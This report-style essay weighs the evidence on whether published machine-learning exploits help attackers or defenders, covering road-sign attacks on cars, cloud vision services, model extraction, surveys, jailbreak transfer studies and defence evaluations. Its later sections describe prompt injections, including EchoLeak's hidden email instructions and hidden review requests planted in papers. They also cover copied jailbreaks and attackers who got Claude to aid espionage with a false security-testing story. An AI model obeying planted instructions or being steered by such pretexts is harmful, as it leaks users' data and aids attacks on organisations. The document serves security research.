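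Wang and colleagues had only black-box access to the cars. They took three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, built each on two research models, and put the resulting patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, for a total of 90 runs.

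Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, a success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent when the same attacks were transferred between research models. The cars recognised ordinary signs in every run. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the lower rate, because two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals on the models they were designed for, and the third did better.

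The average is a little misleading because both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, where two of the six altered signs worked every time. Someone who puts up a published pattern and waits for passing traffic will usually fail, but an attacker who wants to fool a particular model of car can rent one and try several patterns first. Testing all the signs took the researchers a little over two hours per car.

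Laboratory results were no guide to which attack would succeed. The one with the best transfer rate in its original paper never worked on a car, although that paper had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle. The one with the worst transfer rate worked once:

| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Car tests in which it worked | Average frames missed, white-box | Estimated success against a car with memory, white-box |
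|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The last two columns come from the researchers' own tests on research models and concern a feature they found in three of the four cars. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. These three cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

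A car with this kind of memory needs only one good look at a sign to register it, so an attack that hides a real sign has to work every time, while an attack that shows a fake sign has to work only once. If the car has five chances to register a sign, and an attack works half the time at each, independently of the others, it will hide a real sign about 3 percent of the time and show a fake one about 97 percent of the time.

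However, memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car on which two of them worked had memory. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the cars' software, so they say only that memory may be a major factor.

The results are reassuring only about attacks that hide signs. The researchers did not test fake signs on the cars, and their estimates for one of the three attacks suggest that fake signs would work better. Across six research models, that attack's fake signs would fool a car with memory 64 percent of the time, and its hidden signs 12 percent of the time. The study also included only attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, which left out the redesigned attacks from Wang's earlier work.

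With only three runs per combination, a few of the 28 failures could be attacks that sometimes work, though it is unlikely that many are. An attack that works 20 percent of the time has about an even chance of failing three times in a row (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The researchers estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

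The researchers reported the results to all four manufacturers. The paper mentions no fix, even for the car that failed, but it provides the best support so far for Lohn and Hoffman's testing premise. No one could have identified the vulnerable car from a version number or the published transfer rates, and the researchers found out only by driving it past the signs. As in the simulation study, they first had to rebuild the attacks because there was no public code.

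### Image recognition in the cloud

Mao, Fu and colleagues used far more trials in an older study, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022). They attacked the image-recognition services that Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu sold over the internet. They had only the black-box access of ordinary paying customers and relied entirely on transfer, submitting images that had been altered to fool other models. They altered 200 pictures in 180 ways for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female, which produced 36,000 images per task.

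On the object task, the services' average error rates on the altered images ranged from about 6 to 23 percent. On the face task, which Google did not offer, they ranged from about 3 to 12 percent. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the companies by these figures, which depend on the ten kinds of object they chose and which labels they counted as correct. The rates also include any images that a service would have mislabelled without the attack.

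No single laboratory figure can be compared with these. Mao and colleagues instead checked six conclusions from earlier laboratory studies about what makes attacks transfer. One held up, two held up partly and three did not. For example, those studies had suggested that simpler substitute models produce better attacks, but on the real services a substitute of medium complexity could do better than both simpler and more complex ones. They conclude that choosing a good substitute takes trial and error. An attacker who follows the published advice may therefore do worse than the papers suggest.

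The averages describe an inexperienced attacker who picks a method at random. One of the simplest methods, the fast gradient sign method from the previous section, did better than average, while some of the most sophisticated did worse. Random noise did better still. The researchers added noise to each picture until it fooled their own model, without calculating which pixels mattered, then sent it to the services. Misclassification rates ranged from 16.5 to 39.1 percent. Heavy noise is more visible than a calculated change, so it is useless to an attacker who must avoid notice. Other attackers would have gained little from published attack code, as with the simple edits that Alecci and colleagues tried.

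Mao and colleagues informed the companies, and Amazon and Baidu confirmed this. The notice was mainly meant to keep the companies from using the altered images, and the paper does not report any changes to the services. The researchers published their code and results. The services have had years to change since then, so the success rates describe them only as they were at the time. The finding that laboratory rules often failed is the more lasting result.

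### Attacks on the whole system

All these studies started with an attack on a model and then looked for a product to try it on. Security teams more often start with the product and ask how someone might break it. Ivan Evtimov, whose stickers fooled a road-sign classifier in 2017, took this approach with colleagues at Microsoft. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes what they learned from examining deployed systems with millions of users. They had full access to the software and models.

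They found that adversarial examples were only one way to attack the systems, and that much cruder attacks were more likely in practice and just as hard to defend against. For instance, an attacker who can send images directly to a model can often replace the whole picture instead of subtly altering it. Many of the vulnerabilities came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. In one case, a model that should have rejected invalid inputs let them through, and the models after it processed data they were never designed to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. The Gmail attack was similar because an attacker who fooled the router did not have to fool the PDF scanner.

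This limits how useful a published exploit is to defenders and attackers. A company that runs an adversarial-example exploit against its model and sees it fail has tested only one method of attack, and perhaps not the most likely one. An attacker who can succeed with a cruder method has little use for the exploit.

Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. The researchers recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They also found that physical adversarial examples were unstable on video, so a defender could treat sudden changes in a model's output as a sign of attack. The failed first attempts and the instability on video support Lohn and Hoffman's view that these exploits are brittle, but they are weaker evidence than the tests above. Evtimov and colleagues do not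 name the products or report the number of attempts or the success rates, so outsiders cannot check their findings or compare them with laboratory figures.

### Part of a language model

Some machine-learning exploits work as well on deployed products as they do in the laboratory. One such attack, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), used ordinary customer access to extract information that OpenAI had kept secret about its models.

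A language model picks each word by scoring every entry in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. It calculates those scores from a list of internal numbers, usually a few thousand. The model's last layer is the table of weights that converts these numbers into scores. Suppose there are three internal numbers and ten words. Every set of ten scores is then a mixture of the same three patterns, so once an attacker has seen three sufficiently different sets, a fourth contains no new pattern. Counting the independent patterns therefore reveals the length of the internal list, which is a clue to the size of the whole model. Further calculation recovers the last layer itself, except for a mathematical transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

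Carlini and colleagues first tried the attack on six models with public weights, and in five cases the length they recovered was off by about one at most. They then attacked five OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were exactly right. The attack cost $1 or $2 for each of three older models, and $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5, which took up to 40 million queries each. Extracting the complete last layer of two of the older models cost $4 and $12. The attack is so reliable because it uses a mathematical fact about how such models produce their scores, whereas transferring an adversarial example depends on two models happening to share a weakness.

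The researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others that might have been open to a variant of the attack. They published the paper only after OpenAI and Google had responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper explains the method in full and gives the lengths for the three older models, which OpenAI had retired. At OpenAI's request, it omits the lengths for GPT-3.5. The researchers never ran the full extraction on GPT-3.5, which they estimated would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, and they deleted the data they had taken.

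This was coordinated disclosure much as the React team practised it, but with a mitigation instead of a patch. It was possible because each vendor could protect all its customers by changing one interface, although some customers lost a useful feature or had to pay more for it. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, and another research group found it independently at about the same time. That is a good reason to warn vendors quickly and to publish once they have acted. It also suggests that publication gave capable attackers little they could not have worked out themselves.

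The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing a model's last layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers. The exploit was reliable but of limited use, so it only partly fits Lohn and Hoffman's misuse premise, which combines reliability with usefulness.

### What a successful test leaves open

Researchers choose their targets for convenience as well as importance. Wang's team tested the cars it could borrow or rent, Carlini's team tested the models it had permission to attack, and Nasr's team tested a model whose parameters were public. Combining their results would therefore not give a success rate for commercial products in general. The choice of targets could bias the results in either direction. Researchers may prefer targets they expect to break, since a successful attack makes a more striking paper, but vendors that give permission may have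 better security than those that refuse.

Test results also go out of date, sometimes because vendors change their products in response to the tests. Gmail no longer uses the version of Magika that Nasr's team attacked, and the interfaces that Carlini's team used have changed. A cloud provider can also replace a model without telling customers, so a customer who wants to know whether an old attack still works has to run it again, which is easier if the code is public.

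None of these studies compared attackers who had a published exploit with attackers who did not. The people involved were experts, several of whom had invented well-known attacks, and they often had help from the vendor or from researchers who had written earlier papers. Their successes show what skilled people can do to a product, but provide little evidence of how many less skilled people could do the same with finished code, which is the number that matters most in deciding whether to publish.

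A successful test also doesn't show that criminals would use the exploit. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down, which works on human drivers and every make of car. An attacker trying to get malware past Gmail can send a link instead of an attachment. An exploit is attractive only if it is easier or safer than such alternatives, and finding out whether attackers think it is requires looking at what they do.

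## Surveys and incident records: which attacks are met in practice

Attackers rarely describe their methods, so most evidence about attacks comes from the people they target. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of an AI-based workflow, product or system. Twenty-four (17.3 percent) said they had, and the researchers asked each for a short description.

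Only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. Four described ordinary security problems, such as intruders using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Six described data breaches probably unrelated to machine learning, and nine left the description blank or gave one too vague to classify.

Three of the five attacks were evasion and two were poisoning. In one evasion case, job applicants submitted many applications to work out what a recruitment system preferred. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One report of poisoning was vague. In the other, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the five descriptions mentions an exploit or published research, and the sabotage required no technical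 skill.

The true number may be a little higher than five. When asked later about a different attack, one participant described users who tested which comments set off a spam filter and in effect published their findings to one another. This is evasion, but it is not counted among the five. The count may also be low because up to a quarter of the participants were academics without industry experience.

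The survey is less useful for measuring which attacks people ought to worry about. As a check, the researchers included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

### What outsiders can reach

In a second survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to the system they worked on. The largest group, 32.8 percent, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1 percent gave them no access to the training data, the model or its outputs.

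The researchers compared these answers with the access that published attacks require. Outsiders had enough access for a white-box evasion attack in 4.1 percent of cases, for a black-box evasion attack in 34.6 percent, and for a backdoor attack in 4.7 percent. About a quarter of the participants left at least one access question blank, and the percentages include them, so the real shares are probably somewhat higher.

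Access also depends on how many queries an outsider may submit. Most of the black-box evasion attacks in the comparison need between 100 and 1,000. About 16 percent of participants allowed fewer than 100 queries, too few for most of these attacks. Only 4.8 percent set a limit between 100 and 1,000, and about 16 percent set no limit.

These figures support the version of Lohn and Hoffman's argument in which testers, but not attackers, can inspect the model. However, 48.1 percent of the participants fine-tuned models made by others, and an attack developed on a public original may also work on the fine-tuned version. The survey didn't ask how many of the original models were public.

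### Guessing instead of calculating

At a research seminar in July 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented survey results in which practitioners, when asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, tended to reply "Why do so?" People from industry kept remarking that real attackers guess. The discussion led six researchers from universities and companies, including Meta and Norton, to write the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). They argued that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, so security teams have had little reason to prioritise defences against the calculated attacks in the research literature.

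They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and harms, and found no incident that involved an adversarial example or a gradient calculation.

They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the model could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined these pages by hand. The vast majority had evaded confident detection simply because they looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. For example, a page that leaves out a company's logo can defeat a detector that identifies pages by their logos.

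This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages that the model classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded any attack that made the model classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence.

A second case study describes Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The upper layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer, does not receive an immediate verdict, and may not know that machine learning was involved. An exploit for one model would solve only a small part of the spammer's problem.

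The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than attack algorithms. Counting queries, as most attack papers do, leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that only three gave any cost in money and none counted human effort.

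Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a tweet reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that the expensive part for a criminal is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark on each, rather than optimising an adversarial example. If he is right, releasing a maintained toolkit saves criminals more than releasing rough code for one kind of altered file. The records for ordinary software fit this view, since attackers or testers tried to exploit most of the flaws that had a ready-made Metasploit module.

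Apruzzese and colleagues nevertheless want more researchers to release their code so that other people can find and correct mistakes in the experiments. Code was available for about half of the 88 papers. Releasing it benefits research whether or not security teams ever run it.

The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper claims more than they think they have shown. In their slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Someone who finds a malicious file usually cannot tell whether its maker calculated the changes or found them by chance. The claim has since spread through citation. elShehaby and Matrawy, writing in 2026 about network intrusion detectors, cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of concrete evidence and do not report a new search.

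Published exploits could help even attackers who never compute gradients. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file-type model, point out that an attacker could instead make random changes, measure how the model responds and keep the best ones. They assume that this attack would proceed much like theirs, with random choices in place of gradients. Publishing code for a random search would also save an attacker work.

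### Eight "real-world" attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed attacks that others had described as real. They took most of their cases from ATLAS, a list kept by the American non-profit MITRE, and added some well-known papers that called their attacks practical. They asked whether anyone would have a reason to carry out each attack, whether there was an easier way to achieve the same goal, and whether ordinary controls would have stopped it.

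| Case | What happened | Why Raff and colleagues see limited risk, or how they would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers disguised malware as harmless files | Researchers told the vendor, which responded; criminal use unconfirmed |
| Machine translation | Researchers copied a model by querying it | The copy covered one pair of languages; building a full service from scratch would make more sense |
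| Facial-recognition leak | A badly configured web service exposed a company's code and training data | The failure was one of basic security |
| Adversarial hat | A printed patch on a hat defeated face recognition | The patch attracts attention and works much less well on other models |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers copied a model and used the copy to evade it | Other parts of the filter still worked |
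| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face checks | Fingerprints or registration in person would have made the fraud harder |
| Bing search results | Google accused Microsoft of copying its results | Microsoft denied it, and copying would not have required machine learning |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech made a system accept the wrong person | The attack seemed to need a known room and a set distance from the microphone |

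The tax-office fraud is the only one of the eight in which criminals clearly profited, obtaining $77 million. They impersonated people convincingly rather than calculating small changes to fool a particular model. The system's owners could have prevented much of the fraud by not relying on faces alone.

The choice of cases affects this result in two ways. Published cases come mostly from researchers, because criminals seldom publish their attacks, so the lack of malice is partly to be expected. Raff and colleagues also left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. This exclusion makes sense in a paper about whether companies need models that resist calculated attacks, but it removes the crude attacks that the phishing data suggest are the most common.

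Their advice to most companies is not to build such robust models yet, because robustness usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. They support this with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy that a robust model loses, and *p* the fraction of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks fool the robust model no more often than other inputs do, and that all errors cost the same. The ordinary model is then wrong on (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* of inputs and the robust one on 1 − *A* + *z*. The two are equal when

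*z* = *A* × *p*

If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth having, before counting the cost of training it.

The Gmail experiment provides real values for two of the three quantities. Training the file-type model to resist ten-byte attacks lowered its accuracy from 99 to 97 percent. If a missed attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the training is worthwhile only if attacks make up more than about 2 percent of all files. But a missed attack can do far more harm, and if it does 100 times as much, the break-even point falls to about 0.02 percent, or one file in 5,000.

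Whether publishing exploits does more good than harm depends on how often attacks occur, and nobody has good figures for that. Raff and colleagues estimate that the rate is almost zero for poisoning and for white-box attacks, and higher for evasion with partial or black-box access, but they say these estimates are their own judgement. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. Publication could change the rate, so a low rate while exploits are scarce would not show that publishing more of them is safe.

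### Attacks that nobody looks for

An organisation that doesn't look for attacks on its models will report none. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that they lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. According to Raff and colleagues, only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to making models robust. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites another study in which practitioners knew little about such threats because their employers put functionality first.

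Successful evasion is especially hard to notice because a filter that wrongly passes a malicious file records it as harmless. If a company discovers the malware later, its staff may correctly conclude that the filter had a gap without asking whether someone had altered the file to exploit it.

The size of this blind spot makes a large difference to how one reads the first survey, in which 3.6 percent of participants described an attack on machine learning. Suppose that an attacked organisation notices with probability *d*. The share that attackers actually reached is then 3.6 percent divided by *d*:

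- if nine in ten notice, it is 4 percent;
- if one in five notices, it is 18 percent;
- if one in 20 notices, it is 72 percent.

The survey is compatible with all three. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested they carried little information, and the researchers could not use them. Participants may not have known how likely they were to notice an attack.

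The absence of reports is weak evidence about attacks that victims would not recognise. This does not make frequent sophisticated attacks likely, because simple tricks still work and attackers have little reason to use anything more sophisticated.

A company can estimate how often its own model is attacked by having experts carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. The method works only if the experts can recognise an attack. If they find none among *n* decisions, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For a thousand decisions, that is 0.3 percent. Ruling out the rate of one in 5,000 from the Gmail example would take about 15,000 decisions. Few companies will pay to check that many, but a large email provider could, and published exploits would give its experts examples of what to look for.

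### Two security products in 2019

ProofPudding, an attack on Proofpoint's email filter, is one of two older cases that count against the claim that machine-learning exploits have little practical use. The filter attached information about its verdicts to the messages it processed. The researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected that information, trained a copy of the model on it, and used the copy to learn what made a message look more acceptable. Messages written using those findings also did better against the real filter. The flaw was assigned CVE-2019-20634, the first CVE for an issue caused by a machine-learning model.

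The ProofPudding attackers needed only to see how the product had scored enough messages, without white-box access to the target or help from the vendor. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the attack left other parts of the filter untouched. Their source for this is Proofpoint's own response, and a vendor has an interest in saying so, though the claim fits what Apruzzese and colleagues describe at Facebook. A vendor can sometimes mitigate a machine-learning vulnerability without retraining. In this case, hiding the scores from outsiders would make the model much harder to copy.

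The Cylance case is a clearer problem for Lohn and Hoffman's misuse premise. Cylance sold an antivirus product that detected malware with a machine-learning model and used a whitelist to prevent false alarms about trusted programs. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber reported that they had reverse-engineered the product and worked out what the whitelist checked for. When they added text from trusted software to a malicious file, the product classified the file as harmless.

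This exploit was less brittle than a painted missile launcher. Finding it took skill, but anyone could use it by adding text to a file. The same text could be reused for different pieces of malware, and customers ran the same product. An attacker could also buy a copy of the product and test the altered malware privately before sending it to a victim. Raff and colleagues generally recommend ordinary controls, but they think strengthening the model was one of the few real options in this case.

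In 2005, 14 years before the Cylance bypass, researchers showed that spammers could get past filters by adding words that appear in legitimate messages. Raff and colleagues describe the bypass as a rediscovery of this "good word" attack. They suggest that better literature might have helped, but the older work was public and the vendor still shipped a product with a similar weakness. Publication only protects people who connect an old result with their own system. Working code that a tester can run against a new product may make that connection easier than a paper about spam does.

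Neither case is a confirmed example of exploitation in the wild. Raff and colleagues class both as attacks that researchers disclosed to the vendor and that criminals had the means and motive to copy, but that may not have been confirmed in use.

### Prompt injection in assistants and agents

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt-injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass confidential information to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

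Researchers demonstrated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, so its statement is stronger evidence than a mere lack of reports, but outsiders cannot check it.

EchoLeak had few of the weaknesses that Lohn and Hoffman saw in earlier exploits. The attack still depended on the employee asking a question that led Copilot to the attacker's email, but the attacker could send many emails on many subjects and needed only one to work. Microsoft hosts Copilot, so defenders lost little by not having the exploit until the company had repaired the flaw.

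There is firmer evidence that people use prompt injection for more modest purposes. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers from 14 institutions that contained hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, for any AI system reading the paper to review it favourably. This is exploitation in the wild because the authors were trying to influence real decisions, although the report did not establish that any reviewer's software followed the instructions.

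The two cases suggest different answers about whether to publish exploits. Hiding a sentence in a document is so simple that withholding an example protects nobody once the idea is known. EchoLeak required its discoverers to get around several protections in turn. A complete account of how they did it would have saved an attacker a great deal of work before the repair, and could still save work against a similar product whose vendor has not made the same repair.

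### Criminals and published jailbreaks

The most direct evidence that attackers reuse published jailbreaks comes from companies that run the models. In January 2025, Google reported attempts by government-backed hacking groups and others to misuse its Gemini models. In a handful of cases, people copied publicly available jailbreak prompts and changed little except the final request, for instance to ask for ransomware, but Gemini refused.

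Attackers do copy what others publish, but in these cases the copied attacks failed. One likely reason is that developers can also read public jailbreaks and train their models to resist them. Google's account is limited because the company could count only the attempts it recognised on its own service, and because a developer has more reason to report failed jailbreaks than successful ones.

More capable attackers have also succeeded with simple lies. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anyone could think of such a story without reading a research paper, so this case provides no evidence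 about rare jailbreaks that take real expertise to find.

### Bugs in machine-learning software

There is much clearer evidence that attackers exploit ordinary bugs in machine-learning software. Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and other applications with language models. Versions before 1.3.0 contained a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that let an attacker run code on the server without a password. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The following month, the security company Trend Micro reported that attackers were using public exploit code to break into unpatched servers and add them to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

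Administrators could check the version number and install a patch, as with the React flaw, so Lohn and Hoffman's argument gives no reason to publish exploits for such bugs more readily than for others.

Shared models can also carry conventional software attacks. Some model file formats can include code that runs when someone loads the file, so a person who downloads and opens a stranger's model may be running the stranger's program. The vulnerability is in the file format and the software that reads it, so improving the model's behaviour would not fix it.

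### The record by type of attack

An attack's reliability, the skill it requires and the evidence of its use are not closely related. Calculated attacks on image recognition dominate the research, but they are the least reliable outside the laboratory. Earlier papers reported success rates above 95 percent for black-box attacks needing fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* attributes the gap between such figures and results on commercial cloud services to common mistakes in the experiments. Most of the attacks that people are known to use take little effort. In the table, "real use" means use by people with something to gain, not demonstrations by researchers.

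| Type of attack | Reliability | Skill needed | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of image recognition | Usually low on products the attacker has not studied; sometimes high on one particular product | High for calculated changes, low for crude edits | Two vehicle errors in a survey, probably not deliberate |
| Evasion of spam, phishing and malware filters | High for some tricks, as with Cylance; lower where a system has several layers | High to find a weakness in a model, often low to use it | Strong for old, cheap tricks; none confirmed for calculated changes |
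| Data poisoning and backdoors | Often poor in thorough tests, according to Raff and colleagues | Access to the data matters more than skill | Two survey reports, one of them sabotage by labellers |
| Model extraction | High for one layer of OpenAI's models; copying a whole product takes far more work | High | No clear case among those that Raff and colleagues reviewed |
| Prompt injection | Depends on the product and its protections | Low for hidden text, high for a chain like EchoLeak | Hidden instructions in research papers, with unknown success |
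| Jailbreaks | Published prompts failed against Gemini; invented cover stories worked against Claude | Low to copy a prompt or tell a simple lie | Confirmed by model developers |
| Bugs in machine-learning software | High on vulnerable versions | Low once exploit code is public | Confirmed, including reuse of public code |

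## Defence experiments: what exploit code shows a tester

Lohn and Hoffman's premise is that defenders need the exploit to test whether a customised model is vulnerable. Nobody seems to have checked this directly by comparing security teams that have an exploit with teams that have only a written description. But there is good evidence on narrower questions, beginning with whether a weakness survives customisation.

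### What a base model's name reveals

Fine-tuning a public model produces parameters that nobody else has, so one person's test does not show whether every fine-tuned copy is vulnerable. With ordinary software, one test largely does show this for all copies of the same version. Knowing which base model was used still helps if its weaknesses carry over to the fine-tuned copies.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how often jailbreaks carry over from a base model to its fine-tuned versions. They took eight public language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on five sets of training data, including mathematics and programming. They then attacked the fine-tuned versions with GCG, a published method that calculates a jailbreak from a model's parameters. In one set of runs they gave GCG the fine-tuned model, as its owner could. In another they gave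 it only the public base model and tried the resulting prompts on the fine-tuned versions. They also designed an attack specifically to carry over. The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests, averaged over the five versions of each base model.

| Attack | Model the attack could inspect | Lowest of the eight | Highest of the eight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Fine-tuned version | 30% | 70% | 50% |
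| GCG | Base model only | 9% | 40% | 22% |
| Tan and colleagues' attack | Base model only | 63% | 89% | 76% |

Lohn and Hoffman's argument depends on testers getting more out of attack code than attackers do, and the first two rows come close to measuring that advantage. The same published code worked more than twice as often for someone who could inspect the customised model. But the advantage can easily disappear. In the third row, a better attack succeeded more often using only the base model than GCG did with full access. This comparison is a little unfair to testers, who could also use something stronger than GCG. However, the success rate of another white-box attack in the same experiment ranged from 7 percent on one family of models to 100 percent on another, so a tester would not know in advance which attack to choose.

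Prompts built on a model's own base carried over better than prompts built on an unrelated one, so a company that learns of a jailbreak in its base model should assume that its own version has some of the same weakness. It can't tell how much from the base model's name alone; with GCG, it could be 9 percent or 40 percent. For one model family, Tan and colleagues predicted from the base model's internal workings which jailbreaks would carry over, and were right about three-quarters of the time. All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards, and an automatic classifier decided which attacks had succeeded.

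### Defences that only broke the test

The strongest evidence that attack code corrects false confidence comes from image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which supposedly resisted white-box attackers. Seven relied on disrupting the calculation that an attack uses to find harmful changes to an image. The researchers got past six of these completely and the seventh partially.

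A defence can disrupt an attack's calculations without removing the model's weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest ten before it reaches the model. An attack program tests the effect of raising a pixel from 101 to 102. Both values round to 100, so the program measures no effect, can't tell which way to change the pixel, and fails. The model is still about as easy to fool as before, because raising the pixel to 106 would change the model's input to 110, and enough changes of that kind could fool it. Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by substituting a smooth approximation when they calculated which way to change the input, then checking the result against the real defence.

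This sort of redesign reduced the defended classifier's accuracy on attacked images to 5 percent or less in five of the seven cases. The other two defences, which trained the model on adversarial examples, did not disrupt the calculation and kept accuracies of 47 and 15 percent. The new attacks did not disprove the inventors' claims for the defence that kept 47 percent.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an exploit has stalled: a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps, an attacker who cannot see the parameters does better than one who can, or an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit. The last is a sign of trouble because an unlimited attack could simply replace the picture. Anyone who runs somebody else's exploit needs checks like these, and attack code published on its own doesn't include them.

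By 2020, almost all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences that had passed such tests and appeared at leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, and most gave no protection. They chose the thirteen to cover a variety of ideas, so the result can't be generalised to all defences, but they reported results for every defence they chose.

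This time, Tramèr and colleagues did not have to invent new techniques. The original tests had often missed weaknesses because a defence's inventors reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own, so the existing exploit misled them. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences. They suspected that the original tests were weak partly because earlier papers had printed only the final, successful attack, so they wrote up their reasoning for each defence from the first reading onwards. They also released their code, but the written reasoning probably teaches a tester more. Before submitting the paper, they contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

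Both studies support the testing premise, but the testers were some of the most experienced attackers in the field, and they could read the defences' code. Their results show what an expert can learn by building an exploit. It is less clear whether a company's security team would learn as much by downloading one.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) provides the best evidence on downloaded code. It introduces AutoAttack, a package for people who do not want to design their own attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn. Three use the model's parameters, and the fourth only sends inputs and looks at outputs, which helps when a defence has disrupted the calculation the other three rely on. The user has no settings to adjust, so a careless or overly optimistic choice cannot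 spoil the test.

Poor settings can greatly change a test's result. In one demonstration, Croce and Hein divided all of a classifier's internal scores by a constant, which cannot change any decision because the highest score stays highest. Yet the standard attack of the time worked far better after the division. At the original scale, rounding in the computer's arithmetic had turned nearly all of the attack's measurements into zeros. The test therefore gave very different safety results for two versions of a model that make identical decisions.

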